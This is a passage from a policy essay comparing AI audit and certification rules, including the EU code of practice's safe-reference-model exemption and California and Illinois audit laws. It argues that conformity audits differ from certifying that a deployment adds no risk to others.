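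For each risk, the developer must evaluate the model and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*.

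A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if

- it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment and the developer has found its risks acceptable;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there is no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable.

The developer can then treat a new model as similarly safe or safer if

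- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- it knows of no difference between the two models that is likely to raise the risk.

If information about the reference model is incomplete, or the measurements are uncertain, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin.

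These rules contain much of what a comparative certificate needs, including a named baseline, a small tolerance and a separate test for each risk. The conditions on the reference model resemble those for a reference system in European railway law. The developer needs to know a lot about the reference model, so it would struggle to use a competitor's closed model with secret safeguards.

The exemption for older models is less reassuring. It resembles the American rule that let manufacturers compare new medical devices with any on sale in 1976. A developer can't use an older model if it has good reason to think the model is unacceptably dangerous, but it may never have examined the model closely enough to find such a reason.

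Lightweight benchmarks can also miss a real difference. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions about cyberattacks, drawn separately from the same large pool, and both score 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±10 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow the interval, because neither model could get an easier set by luck. The developer would still have to decide how large a difference is negligible and try equally hard to bring out each model's abilities.

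The comparison also concerns models, not deployments, so it leaves out any growth in the number of users.

No outsider has to confirm that a model qualifies. The developer makes the comparison, reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and can then release the model without an external evaluation of that risk. If its judgement is wrong and it has breached the AI Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

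A sensible reason for the exception is that qualified evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on models that might be more dangerous than their predecessors. But an outsider could check a developer's comparison of a new model with its predecessors in much less time than a full evaluation takes. Requiring that check would turn the exception into something close to a third-party certificate that the new model adds no risk.

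### Do any of them certify that others face no more risk?

| Instrument | Who assesses | Against what | Compulsory? | What the assessor states | If the statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registration from 2029; the audit is voluntary | Results, and that the audit followed the law | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
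| California SB 813 | IVO designated by the state | Methods that the IVO proposes and the state considers | No | No set wording | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | Licensed IVO, perhaps assigned by the state | Standards that the state would set | Would be | Unredacted findings for regulators | Possible loss of licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | The developer's own safety plan | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer followed its plan | No board to discipline the auditor |
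| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | No | Whether the controls operate as intended | No penalty in the accord |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42006 | Certification body | Management-system standard | No | The management system conforms | Loss of the certificate or of accreditation |
| EU code of practice | Developer, plus outsiders unless an exception applies | The developer's criteria for acceptable risk, or a reference model | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act's duties are not | Outsiders report test results; the developer judges the risk | Fines for the developer if it breached the AI Act |

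AB 1405, the Illinois law, the White House accord and the ISO standards all concern conformity with the law, a plan, a set of controls or a management standard. SB 813, the November proposals and the European code allow outsiders to examine the risk itself. But none of the seven requires an outsider to certify that other people face no more risk than they would without the deployment, and none requires a separate result for each affected group.

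### The case for starting with conformity

A conformity audit can begin before anyone knows how to measure added risk well. An auditor needs dated records to check whether a company tested a model before releasing it, but might need a study with thousands of participants to certify that the model hardly raises novices' success in the laboratory.

Whether a company followed its plan is also easier to verify than an estimate of a model's added risk, on which two teams may honestly disagree. Auditors who read the same plan and records should usually agree on whether the company ran the tests it promised. If an auditor reports that it did and the records show otherwise, a regulator can establish that the statement was false.

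*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, argues that because AI changes so quickly, governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act too soon and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence about how they manage risk. Officials can use that evidence to check the companies' claims and later write better rules. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step, and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the state learns of serious incidents.

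This is a good argument for collecting evidence early. It depends on companies recording what a later risk assessment would need, such as what happened when safeguards failed, how many users there were and how older models performed. An auditor who only confirms that a committee met four times a year will add little to that evidence.

The Malackowskis argue that someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. Their examples are Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894; the Chicago Board of Trade, which graded grain; and the profession of financial auditing, which grew out of the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Only the financial auditors resemble the people who will check an AI company against its own plan. The other two examples are better arguments for testing AI systems directly, because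 they involved examining the products and the grain themselves.

### When people mistake conformity for safety

The public may take a conformity audit as proof that an AI system is safe. When Newsom signed the two California laws, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that Californians "deserve to know" that the AI systems shaping their lives "are safe and secure", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the audits her law regulates assess internal controls. If the law's sponsor describes its purpose that way, customers, jurors and journalists are unlikely to distinguish a conformity audit from proof of safety.

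Conformity audits can also reward companies for promising little. In an invented example, two companies each release four models in a year. Each measures how many more amateurs out of 100 can break into a practice network with its model than with the best tools already available.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in its safety plan | Test each model within 60 days after release | Test each model before release, and hold back any that adds more than 2 successes |
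| What it did | Tested all four on time | Tested all four before release, but filed one report two weeks late |
| Largest increase found | 15 successes | 1 success |
| Finding of the conformity audit | No deficiencies | One deficiency |

Company A gets the cleaner report even though one of its models is much more dangerous. Company B could get an equally clean report next year by removing the filing deadline from its plan. A law can reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for what safety plans must contain, but the auditor will still judge each company mostly by what it chose to promise.

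Some harms fall outside the frameworks that California requires, which deal with catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes such risks as incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause losses above $1 billion through theft or damage. A health chatbot could injure hundreds of people a year, one at a time, and be far more dangerous than the telephone nurse it replaced, without affecting an audit of its developer's framework.

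A conformity audit can support a comparative claim if the plan contains one. To check that no model added more than 2 successes, Company B's auditor must examine the baseline, the experiment and the statistics as well as the dates. A legislature could require every safety plan to state a baseline and a tolerance for each serious harm, and a method for measuring the difference. Company A could then no longer pass by testing its models on time and releasing them regardless of the results.
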